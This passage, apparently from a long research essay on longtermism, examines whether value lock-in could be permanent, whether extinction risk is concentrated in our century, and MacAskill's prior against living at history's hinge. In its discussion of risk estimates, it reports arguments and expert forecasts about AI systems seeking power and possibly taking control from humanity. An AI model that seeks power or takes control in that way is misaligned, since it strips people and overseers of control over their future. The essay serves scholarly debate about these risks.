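| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a billion | almost 100% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |

To last a billion years, a transition would therefore need a yearly chance of reversal near one in a billion, and even then it would have a less than 50% chance of lasting that long. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten billion. History has no comparable example. The Catholic Church has lasted nearly 2,000 years, but we can't infer from a record of that length that its yearly risk of ending is much below one in a few thousand.

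The risk need not stay constant. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. If it has a 10% chance of failing at each stage, it has about a 6% chance of getting through the 27 stages needed to reach a billion years, which is low but far higher than the chance in the first row of the table. If the chance of failure also halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. So a regime wouldn't need to start with technology that could keep it in power for a billion years, as long as its risk of failure fell quickly enough.

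Uncertainty about a regime's yearly risk of ending also raises its chance of lasting a very long time. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is one in ten billion. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting a billion years, nearly all of it from the case in which the risk is tiny. If we knew instead that the risk was the average of the two, about 0.09%, we would expect the regime to end within a few thousand years.

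The same arithmetic suggests that some kind of lock-in will happen eventually. Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting new chances to change its mind, while a few years under a government that favours it could be enough to make it permanent. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% a year, it would be almost certain within 10,000 years. But the chance in any particular century would be less than 10%, so this argument gives little reason to expect lock-in in ours.

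A regime can also matter for the next century without being permanent. One that faces a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse has about a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. If it took power in 2090, it could leave people in the 22nd century with very little influence, even though it would almost certainly be gone by the year 12,000.

Tarsney builds this kind of decay into a model of what a donor can achieve. The donor hopes to put the world into some better state and keep it there. Two sorts of event can cancel the effect. Suppose reformers win a good constitution in 2090. A coup in 2400 might abolish it. Or, if the reformers had failed, people in 2400 might have adopted the same constitution anyway. From then on, it makes no difference what happened in 2090. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, and in his model the expected value of the donor's effort is

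p × ∫ V(t) × e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

where p is the amount by which the donor raises the probability of the better state, V(t) is how much better that state is at time t, and r is the expected number of cancelling events per year. The factor e<sup>−rt</sup> is the chance that none has happened yet. The integral adds up the value over all future times until the universe can no longer support life, and the clock starts 1,000 years from now.

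His worked example compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He deliberately picks numbers that weaken the case for longtermism, including a p of 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity eventually spreads to other stars, preventing extinction is the better use of the money as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million, or one event every 83 million years. If p is instead one in ten billion and there is 100 times as much value on Earth as today, the limit for staying on Earth rises to about 0.006 a year.

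Space makes persistence especially valuable because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. In the model, reducing r from one event per 10,000 years to one per 100,000 makes the donation about 10,000 times as valuable, since the effect lasts ten times as long and reaches up to a thousand times as many stars. Tarsney adds that the case for longtermism may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people are reluctant to act on.

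He also suspects that r is higher for reforms of values and institutions than for extinction, because later people can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. He is surely right about the reforms we know of. Those who argue that AI could lock in values or institutions are in effect claiming that this difference could disappear.

### Objections to permanence

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long disputed the idea of a sudden AI takeover, doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it degrades over time.

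The comparison with firms and nations seems weaker than the one with software. Firms consist of people who leave and die, and no firm has been able to consult an exact copy of its founder. Software mostly stops working because the world around it changes while the code stays the same, and an AI constitution would have that problem too. The surest solution is to stop the world from changing, so Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth and is willing to give up economic growth and new technology.

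Competition is a more serious obstacle. Karnofsky concedes that technology seems much less likely to remove it than to remove death or natural disasters, but he suggests three ways it might end. Whoever first automates science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. All three are plausible but far from certain.

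Continued competition may not keep the future open. It might favour the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings until they fill the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. Hanson distinguishes this process from a takeover and thinks it might make values converge in the long run. The outcome would then be predictable even though nobody had chosen it. The start of such a contest could count as a final transition, but only if people had a real chance to prevent it.

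The distances between stars raise a different problem. The far edge of the Milky Way's disk is about 130,000 light years away, so a government on Earth would hear of a rebellion there 130,000 years late. Bostrom's definition also implies that a world government stops being a singleton once independent colonies exist within reach. Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could carry the same error-corrected values, along with rules for settling differences between colonies that meet again. A cautious government could also settle only a few nearby stars and forbid anyone else to leave.

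Distance might even make a transition more final. If independent groups leave in all directions, humanity may permanently lose the ability to coordinate, which Finnveden and colleagues count as a lock-in event. And if defenders can always hold a star system, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. The race to claim stars might begin quickly, since MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to the other galaxies within reach.

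Aliens are the one exception that both sides accept. Hanson expects our descendants to meet rival civilizations in roughly a billion years, so in his view the question is not whether a transition would last forever. How much this matters depends on how long the future is. A billion years is nearly all the time left on Earth, but only a thousandth of a trillion-year future.

The threat from unforeseen technology is harder to rule out, since nobody can list the inventions that might bring down a regime a million years from now. Tarsney notes that most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable 100 years ago. One reply is that inventions will run out at technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has discovered essentially everything it could. Before then, a dominant government could adopt each invention first or ban research into it. But a government that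 bans too much research may not develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about hacking, which might do more damage in a world with centralised power than in a divided one.

They still think that, aliens aside, a society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. That seems high for a claim about yearly risks below one in a billion, when people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. The case that a society could last a million years is much stronger.

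Finally, people who could lock in their values may decide not to. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might want to build an institution they couldn't later change. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued that trying to lock in today's best guesses risks making errors permanent before anyone notices them.

Restraint of this kind seems to have been rare in history. MacAskill cites the crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. He also cites the executions of Protestants and Catholics under successive English queens a few years apart. Someone who has secured power for ten years will usually see reasons to secure it for another ten, if only to keep it from people they consider worse. Even generous rulers may want to make a few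 things permanent, such as basic rights or a ban on dictatorship.

People may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because any authority strong enough to limit competition and protect a long period of reflection would also be strong enough to impose its own values. The risk seems real, but doing nothing isn't necessarily safer, since unrestrained competition could also end with one winner. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for focusing on institutions that can steer societies away from disaster, which may matter more than deciding in advance what the best future looks like.

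If such institutions succeeded, they might keep the future open for good, so that later generations could go on experimenting but none could close off the choices of the others. Karnofsky thinks creating that world would still be, in an important sense, the most important development of all time, since a permanent tyranny could have taken its place. But it would not be a final transition, because people in the 22nd century and long afterwards would keep most of their power to decide how things turn out.

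## Whether the risk of extinction is concentrated in our time

For humanity, no transition could be more final than extinction. The argument that we are living through Sagan's time of perils has three premises:

1. The risk of extinction is unusually high now.
2. People alive now can reduce it.
3. If humanity survives the next century or few, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

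MacAskill explains why the word "unusually" matters. If the risk will be higher later, the later period might be more important than ours. If it stays high forever, humanity probably doesn't have long left, so there is much less future to save. A high risk that nobody could reduce would be of historical interest but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

The case that our time matters most depends mainly on the claim that the risk of extinction will later fall, although most public argument is about how high the risk is now. A short calculation shows why the later fall matters.

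### What it is worth to cut the risk

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) starts from a deliberately simple model. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, each century has the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Thorstad (2022) credited this model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

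Suppose humanity gets through the present century. That is worth v. The next century adds (1 − r)v on average, the one after adds (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>v, and so on, and the whole series adds up to v/r. Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of getting through rises by f × r, so the expected gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is high, the cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is proportionally less valuable because something else will probably destroy the world soon.

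If the risk of extinction is one in six every century, cutting this century's risk by 10% raises the chance of surviving it by one in 60. A surviving humanity can expect six centuries' worth of value, so the gain is a tenth of one century's value. Removing this century's risk altogether would gain only one century's value. Thorstad (2023) says in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often ignore this background risk when they calculate how much good they can do.

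The gain is much larger if the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect 10,000 centuries' worth of value instead of six, and the same one-in-60 improvement is worth about 167 centuries. In general, if the risk falls to s right after this century, the gain is f × v × r/s. A high risk today therefore strengthens the case for acting today only to the extent that it exceeds the later risk.

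The danger also has to be short. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries, if the risk is 20% per century for as long as the danger lasts:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
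| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long life after it. They should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If they faced the same risk every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

One could object that later centuries will be worth more than ours. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% cut in a constant 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If value grows with the cube of time, it is worth about 60. Steady expansion through space would bring roughly cubic growth, but it would have to start at once. In each case, the cut is worth far more if the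 constant risk is low. With square growth and a risk of 0.2% per century, it is worth nearly 50,000 centuries.

Uncertainty about the future is a bigger problem for Thorstad. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk per century falls from one in six to one in 10,000 after this century, and a 90% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 17 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the case where the risk falls. So Thorstad's result seriously weakens the case for reducing the risk today only if we are nearly sure that it won't fall later, and his doubts about why it would fall don't justify that much confidence.

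To compare the 21st and 22nd centuries in this model, suppose each has a risk of one in six and the risk then drops to 1 in 10,000 per century. Seen from today, a 10% cut in either century's risk is worth about 139 centuries, because humanity has to survive both to reach the safer period. If the two risks differ, the same percentage cut is worth more in the more dangerous century. The time of perils therefore makes reducing risk more valuable in our century than in the next only if most of the danger will have passed by 2100.

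### How high the risk is now

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at one in six. He gave one in ten for AI whose goals conflict with ours, about three fifths of the total, one in 30 for pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He put all natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 combined. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. His estimates also include permanent disasters that people would survive, so the risk of extinction alone is lower.

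Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the risks from AI and pandemics had not clearly moved in either direction. None of the estimates had changed much. In an interview for The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he again put the total risk at roughly one in six.

Recent estimates from other well-known people vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton added that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Averaging the estimates would be a mistake because they don't clearly refer to the same outcome or period.

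The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Assuming that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median AI expert gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and 15% from any cause. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figure for AI falls to 2%. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so these are not estimates of extinction.

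The timing of the risk is more useful than its total for judging whether we live in a time of perils. In the case of rapid progress, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is a rise of about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and about 0.1 points a year after that. Subtracting medians is crude, but the experts seem to expect the yearly risk to halve after 2050, and the time of perils argument needs a much larger fall. If the later rate continued, the risk during the 22nd century alone would be about 10%.

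It is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

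Thorstad (2026) doubts that AI poses a high risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines the common argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that to show that AI threatens our survival, one would have to show that it would seek power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity. He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

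Thorstad is right that the usual argument leaves this gap. But one chatbot's answers are weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do. As Ord says, language models have been trained on so much text about human values that the difficulty is now making them care about ethics, rather than teaching it to them.

The first premise could be true even if these figures are quite inaccurate, because it only requires the risk to be unusually high. According to Mogensen, Ord's case rests mainly on the claim that human-made risks first exceeded natural ones with the arrival of nuclear weapons. Even a 1% risk per century would be 100 times Ord's figure for natural risks.

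There is also some evidence that people can reduce such risks. Ord notes that carbon emissions are now well below the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because governments and companies acted. Several vaccines against Covid were ready within a year, when most experts had expected to wait at least two. But some of the good news came from learning more rather than from action. Scientists used to think that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and they have since narrowed that range to 2.5 to 4°C.

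### Why the risk might fall

Parfit expected people to be safer once they lived on several planets. If three planets each had an independent one-in-six chance of losing their whole population in a given century, the chance of losing all three in that century would be one in 216. Asteroid risks are plausibly independent across planets, but they are a small part of the danger. MacAskill puts the risk from an asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million per year, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. Even if settling other planets removed every natural risk, Ord's estimate of the total risk would still be almost exactly one in six.

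A hostile superintelligence that attacked one planet would probably attack the others too. MacAskill argues that killing everyone on two planets would be only a little harder for it than killing everyone on one. He thinks much the same of permanent totalitarianism and powerful doomsday cults. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine that controlled all life on Earth. People around distant stars might have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but settlement on that scale is probably many thousands of years away, far too late to end a time of perils that lasts only a century or two.

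MacAskill gives two other reasons why living on one planet might make our time special. Today's population is tiny compared with that of a galactic civilization, so one person's resources are a larger share of the total. And anyone can reach almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years. He thinks these facts should considerably raise our estimate of how influential we are. But they apply to the 22nd century almost as well as to ours. Most people will probably still live on Earth then, and a message would take only about an hour to cross even a settled asteroid belt.

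Better institutions could reduce human-made risks directly. Ord hopes for "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low, and thinks substantial progress towards it could take decades. He expects humanity to become more patient, prudent and united as it matures. Thorstad replies that Ord gives few details of how this would happen or how much it would help. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so even a world government would care about fewer than seven times as many people as either of them. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to 20. If the risk fell by that much, from one in six to one in 120, a 10% cut in today's risk would be worth two centuries, compared with 167 if it fell to one in 10,000.

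The pandemic wasn't encouraging either. Ord had expected a clear common threat to unite people. By his account the unity lasted a few months before the response split along political lines, and afterwards Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more precise argument for optimism, based on an economic model. As people get richer, extra consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In the model, the risk at time t is

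δ<sub>t</sub> = δ × C<sub>t</sub><sup>ε</sup> × H<sub>t</sub><sup>−β</sup>

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of the safety sector, and the other terms are constants. The risk may rise for several centuries. But if society divides its resources in the best possible way, and consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety spending lowers it, the risk eventually falls exponentially towards zero.

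Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts it, partly because the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. And countries spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people. Even if the model is right, several centuries of rising risk would put the peak after 2100, which would favour the 22nd century over ours.

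AI could make the risk of extinction fall much faster. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper, but it now seems the most important one. A superintelligence that shared our aims could detect new diseases, design cures and stop people from building weapons. If a hostile system could kill people on several planets, a friendly one of similar strength could presumably protect them.

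The friendly system would have to do much more than be harmless. If the risk from AI in Ord's figures disappears after this century and nothing else changes, a risk of about 7% per century remains, and cutting today's risk by 10% is worth only a quarter of a century. To bring the total risk down to 1 in 10,000 per century, AI would also have to suppress almost every other human-made danger, and keep doing so for thousands of centuries. A system with that much lasting power would come close to lock-in. If it arrived before 2100, the 21st century would be the last dangerous one, but choosing what it protects could matter as much as surviving until then.

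### Why the risk might rise

People think the risk is high today because recent technology is so destructive. As Thorstad points out, the 22nd century will have even more powerful technology, so by the same reasoning the risk will go up unless people get better at managing it.

Weapons may become cheaper and easier to make. Ord notes that new techniques in biology quickly spread to people with less skill and simpler laboratories, and that language models could speed this up. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who are able to, the more likely it is that one of them will. Suppose each person with this ability has an independent one-in-a-million chance per century of killing everyone. With 10,000 such people, the risk is about 1% per century, and with a million it is about 63%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but this risk could grow a great deal without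 anyone becoming more malicious.

Nuclear weapons could also become more dangerous. In 2024 Ord thought that stockpiles, which had been shrinking since 1986, would most likely start to grow again. He had rated the existential risk from nuclear war as low partly because scientists knew of no way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, which might not hold for much larger ones.

If the risk of extinction is one in six this century, one in three in the next, and 1 in 10,000 in each century after that, then cutting the 22nd century's risk by 10% is worth about 278 centuries from today's point of view. Cutting our own century's risk by 10% is worth about 111.

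A rise isn't inevitable, because defences can also improve. Ord is enthusiastic about machines that can spot an unknown virus by reading all the genetic material in a sample, and about cleaning indoor air with better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Both would work against many diseases, including engineered ones, and research on them doesn't help attackers. But halving or even quartering the risk would not bring it close to 1 in 10,000. Apart from protective AI, none of the proposed causes seems likely to reduce it that much by 2100.

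### From survival to the quality of the future

Some longtermists have recently become less concerned with extinction and more concerned with what kind of future the survivors will have. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift towards dangers such as a small group seizing extreme power. She suggests this happened partly because AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected, AI has progressed gradually enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, and American politics has become more worrying. She also suspects that some people have followed the fashion.

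MacAskill went further in a comment on her post. He gave less than a 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, but more than 50% that something will meaningfully affect the long-term value of the civilization that does spread. Even if AI took power from humanity, he thought humans had perhaps an 80% chance or more of still existing after 2100. Keeping some people alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so the AI would need only a slight wish to do so.

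If he is right, Thorstad's assumption that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value is wrong for AI, the largest risk on Ord's list. AI safety work would then mostly affect who guides the future rather than whether there is one. Hutchinson is not fully convinced, because she thinks attempts to change the far future nearly always lose their effect, often within years, while extinction is clearly permanent.

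Ben Millwood, another commenter, replied that preventing extinction makes a lasting difference only if the risk later becomes extremely low, because otherwise we only delay it. He added that if spreading through space makes humanity safe, it might preserve people's ideas and social structures just as well. Anyone who expects the time of perils to end that way therefore has a reason to take value lock-in seriously too.

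## How unlikely it is that the decisive time is now

Theories of lock-in and of a time of perils tend to place the decisive period close to the present. MacAskill thinks this alone should make us doubt them, because so many other periods could have been decisive instead. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, he separated the claim that a very short period settles most of what could vary about the future from the claim that we are living in that period. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect that period to come in the year 5000. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he added that people who accept the second claim must suppose that almost nobody outside their own small group has noticed.

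### A very low starting point

The prior probability of a claim is how likely we think it is before looking at the specific evidence for it. MacAskill gets his prior from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were an observer picked at random from your reference class (the group you compare yourself with). Mogensen illustrates the rule with a party. If you are one of 20 guests and learn that the host secretly admires 4 of them, you should be 20% confident that the host admires you.

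MacAskill applies the rule to the chance that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, he expects about a trillion trillion people to come. The chance of being in the top million is then one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million, similar to that of winning a lottery.

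Philosophers disagree about whether to add a second rule, the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence that many observers exist. MacAskill accepts this rule but doesn't need it here, because he takes the number of people as given and asks how likely a given person is to rank near the top.

Evidence can overcome a low prior if it is strong enough. We measure its strength by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. We multiply the prior odds by this number to get the new odds. A prior of one in 100 million means odds of 1 to 100 million. A Bayes factor of 10 million turns these into odds of 1 to 10, or roughly a one in ten chance.

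MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for a time of perils or for lock-in are informal and concern future events. They don't rest on data or well-understood mechanisms, and few outsiders had examined them closely when he wrote. They would need three million times the weight of a barely significant trial, and he could not see why anyone should give them that much.

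### Why the claim is fishy

Yet enormous Bayes factors are common in everyday life. If you shuffle a pack and deal out all 52 cards, the chance of getting exactly that sequence was about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, and you are still right to believe that you saw it. MacAskill therefore needs a further reason to distrust the hinge of history claim. He illustrates that reason with another deal of cards.

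Suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce this sequence as any other, but you should now suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if you had thought the chance of an unshuffled pack was only one in a million, that explanation is now about 10<sup>62</sup> times more likely than a coincidence. A jumbled sequence doesn't raise the same suspicion, because no plausible alternative would explain it better.

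MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it is improbable and a reasonably plausible alternative would explain why it seems true. If we seem to be living at the most influential time ever, the alternative explanation is that we are reasoning badly. Concluding that we live in the 1,047th most influential century would not raise the same worry.

MacAskill gives several reasons to expect people to reason badly about whether the decisive time is now. People see the events around them much more vividly than those of the distant past or future. Li Si, a philosopher in Qin-dynasty China, urged his ruler to crush the feudal lords and unify the world because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want more action to prevent extinction may also overstate the danger without meaning to. The public has often overreacted to new technology, including trains and bicycles, though MacAskill admits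 that these are only anecdotes.

Li Si exaggerated, but he was right that something important was about to happen. The Qin unified China, and although their dynasty collapsed about 15 years later, the empire they founded served as a model for some two thousand years.

The 2019 post estimates the effect of false alarms by assuming that people at the real hinge of history would certainly have seeming evidence of it, and that people in one out of every 100 other centuries would too. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000. MacAskill considers one century in 100 a cautious guess, since people might have believed they were at the hinge during the rise of Christianity or Islam, the Reformation, or either world war.

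Some commenters on the post doubted that this feeling was so common. One suspected that before modern times most people thought society either stood still or moved in cycles, whatever anyone did. Another pointed out that Isaac Newton made the opposite mistake. Newton seems to have noticed that many inventions were recent and explained this by supposing that comets regularly wiped out intelligent species, so humans were just making up for lost time. This one case barely changes MacAskill's calculation, which depends on how often people wrongly think their own time is special, but it does suggest that assuming your own time is ordinary isn't a safe default either.

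### When survival is in doubt

As Mogensen complains, MacAskill builds an astronomical future population into the claim. So if we knew the claim was true, we would know that humanity will survive for a very long time, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

One could repair the wording by saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a high risk of extinction. One might then take one divided by that number as the prior. MacAskill did something like this in 2019. He supposed that civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, so that it lasts at least a million centuries on average, and concluded that the prior for any one century is about one in a million.

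Mogensen points out that this is a mistake. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If we knew that N was equal to n, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/n. Since we don't know N, we have to average these chances over all its possible values:

Pr(we are in the top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

The result can be very different from 1/E(N). If a party is equally likely to have 10 guests or 1,000, the expected number is 505, and one divided by 505 is about 0.2%. But your chance of being the host's favourite is the average of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, or about 5%, nearly all of which comes from the 10-guest case.

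Humanity could be in a similar position. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people will follow. The first possibility contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, to the prior, and the second adds practically nothing. The prior is therefore about ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion.

One in 77,000 is still a small chance, but mostly because billions of people are alive today, rather than because of how many may live in the future. Even if we were certain to be the last generation, a randomly chosen person would have only a one in 7,700 chance of being in the top million.

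For whole centuries, the same correction gives much higher numbers. William Kiely worked this out in the comments on the 2019 post, before Mogensen wrote. If civilization has a 10% chance of ending this century and otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries, the prior that ours is the most influential of the remaining centuries is just over 10%. If the risk is instead 1% in every century, up to a limit of 1,000 centuries, the prior is about 4.7%.

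MacAskill accepted the correction, but replied that the extra probability comes from short futures, where being the most influential person doesn't matter much. He argued that longtermists should therefore consider only the possible worlds with a huge future, where the prior is as tiny as before. Kiely answered that a future might be short because the people alive now failed to prevent a catastrophe they could have prevented. Those people had the power to bring about a huge future, even though they didn't use it.

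Kiely seems to be right about catastrophes that people can prevent. MacAskill defines influence by what a person could do, whether or not they do it, so he can't leave out worlds in which influential people fail. MacAskill's restriction is reasonable if nobody could have prevented the catastrophe.

One could defend the low prior by counting the dead too. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so the chance of being among the million most influential of all time is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen thinks this does little to help MacAskill, because donors can't send money to the past, so the dead don't compete for their resources. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, which is itself unlikely under the self-sampling assumption.

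### Should early times get more weight?

Toby Ord also objected to the prior, in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. MacAskill treats every person or century in a long future as equally likely to be the most influential. Ord thinks the probability should fall over time, because extinction and lock-in can each happen only once. If every century that begins without such an event has a 10% chance of one, the chance that it first happens is 10% for the next century, 9% for the second, and 8.1% for the third.

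We don't know the true chance per century, but the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for such cases. If every possible chance seemed equally likely at the start and the event has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Ord prefers a variant that gives more initial weight to very high and very low chances, which makes the result 1/(2n + 2).

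*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so these formulas give about one in 2,000 and one in 4,000 for the present century. Ord argues that we should count lives instead of years, since events depend on people. About one in 20 of the people who have ever lived are alive now. By that count, the chance of a first decisive event in the coming century is about 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred version. Ordinary evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%.

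MacAskill replied that he felt as if someone were pulling a rabbit out of a hat. Laplace's rule gives absurd results when applied to other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if they knew that billions would follow. The probabilities also don't always add up to 100%. If exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives only a 75% chance that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be. The results also depend on whether we start counting from the Industrial Revolution, the first humans or the first mammals.

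Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength or beauty when the total number of people is known, but would use it where an early event prevents later ones. This distinction is sound, since extinction today would prevent extinction in 500 years, while a strong person today doesn't stop a stronger one from being born then. Counting lives also makes the starting date less important, because populations were tiny for most of prehistory.

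He admitted a more serious problem, which is that his prior, in its simplest form, implies that a decisive event should almost certainly have happened already. When time is counted in centuries, the prior gives only a one in 2,001 chance that none would have happened by now. Another commenter suggested that such a long period without one should make us strongly favour a very low chance per century, which would lower the estimate for our century again.

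Ord pointed out a corresponding problem with MacAskill's prior. It leaves almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in during the next century, even after we take the evidence into account. It seems wrong that we could learn so much about nuclear war or engineered diseases from a guess about the size of the future population.

In his later chapter, MacAskill called Ord's proposal "a red herring". He agreed that early people may well be more influential, but wanted to treat the reasons for this as evidence rather than build them into the prior. Ord thought they now agreed that the probability falls over time and disagreed only about how fast. If so, the prior alone can't show that the claim is either hopeless or likely.

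As a compromise, a third commenter averaged over several simple patterns in which influence rises, falls, peaks or stays level. This gave a probability of more than 50% that the decisive time is in the past and about 2% that it is in the next ten centuries. If we exclude the past, which nobody can affect, the next ten centuries get at least 4% of the remaining probability.

### We already seem to be early

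Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argued that most of the improbability of living at the most influential time comes from living so early in history. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion, yet we seem to be among them. If about a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, and ours is the decisive century, then living in it is only ten times less likely than being among the first 100 billion.

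So anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that our time is influential should demand nearly as much for the claim that we are early. But almost everyone accepts that, if humanity has a long future, we are early in it. According to Shlegeris, someone who finds it too great a coincidence that we live so early should conclude that humanity's future is short, or that we are living in a computer simulation of an early period. Neither conclusion implies that real people at the start of a long future have little influence.

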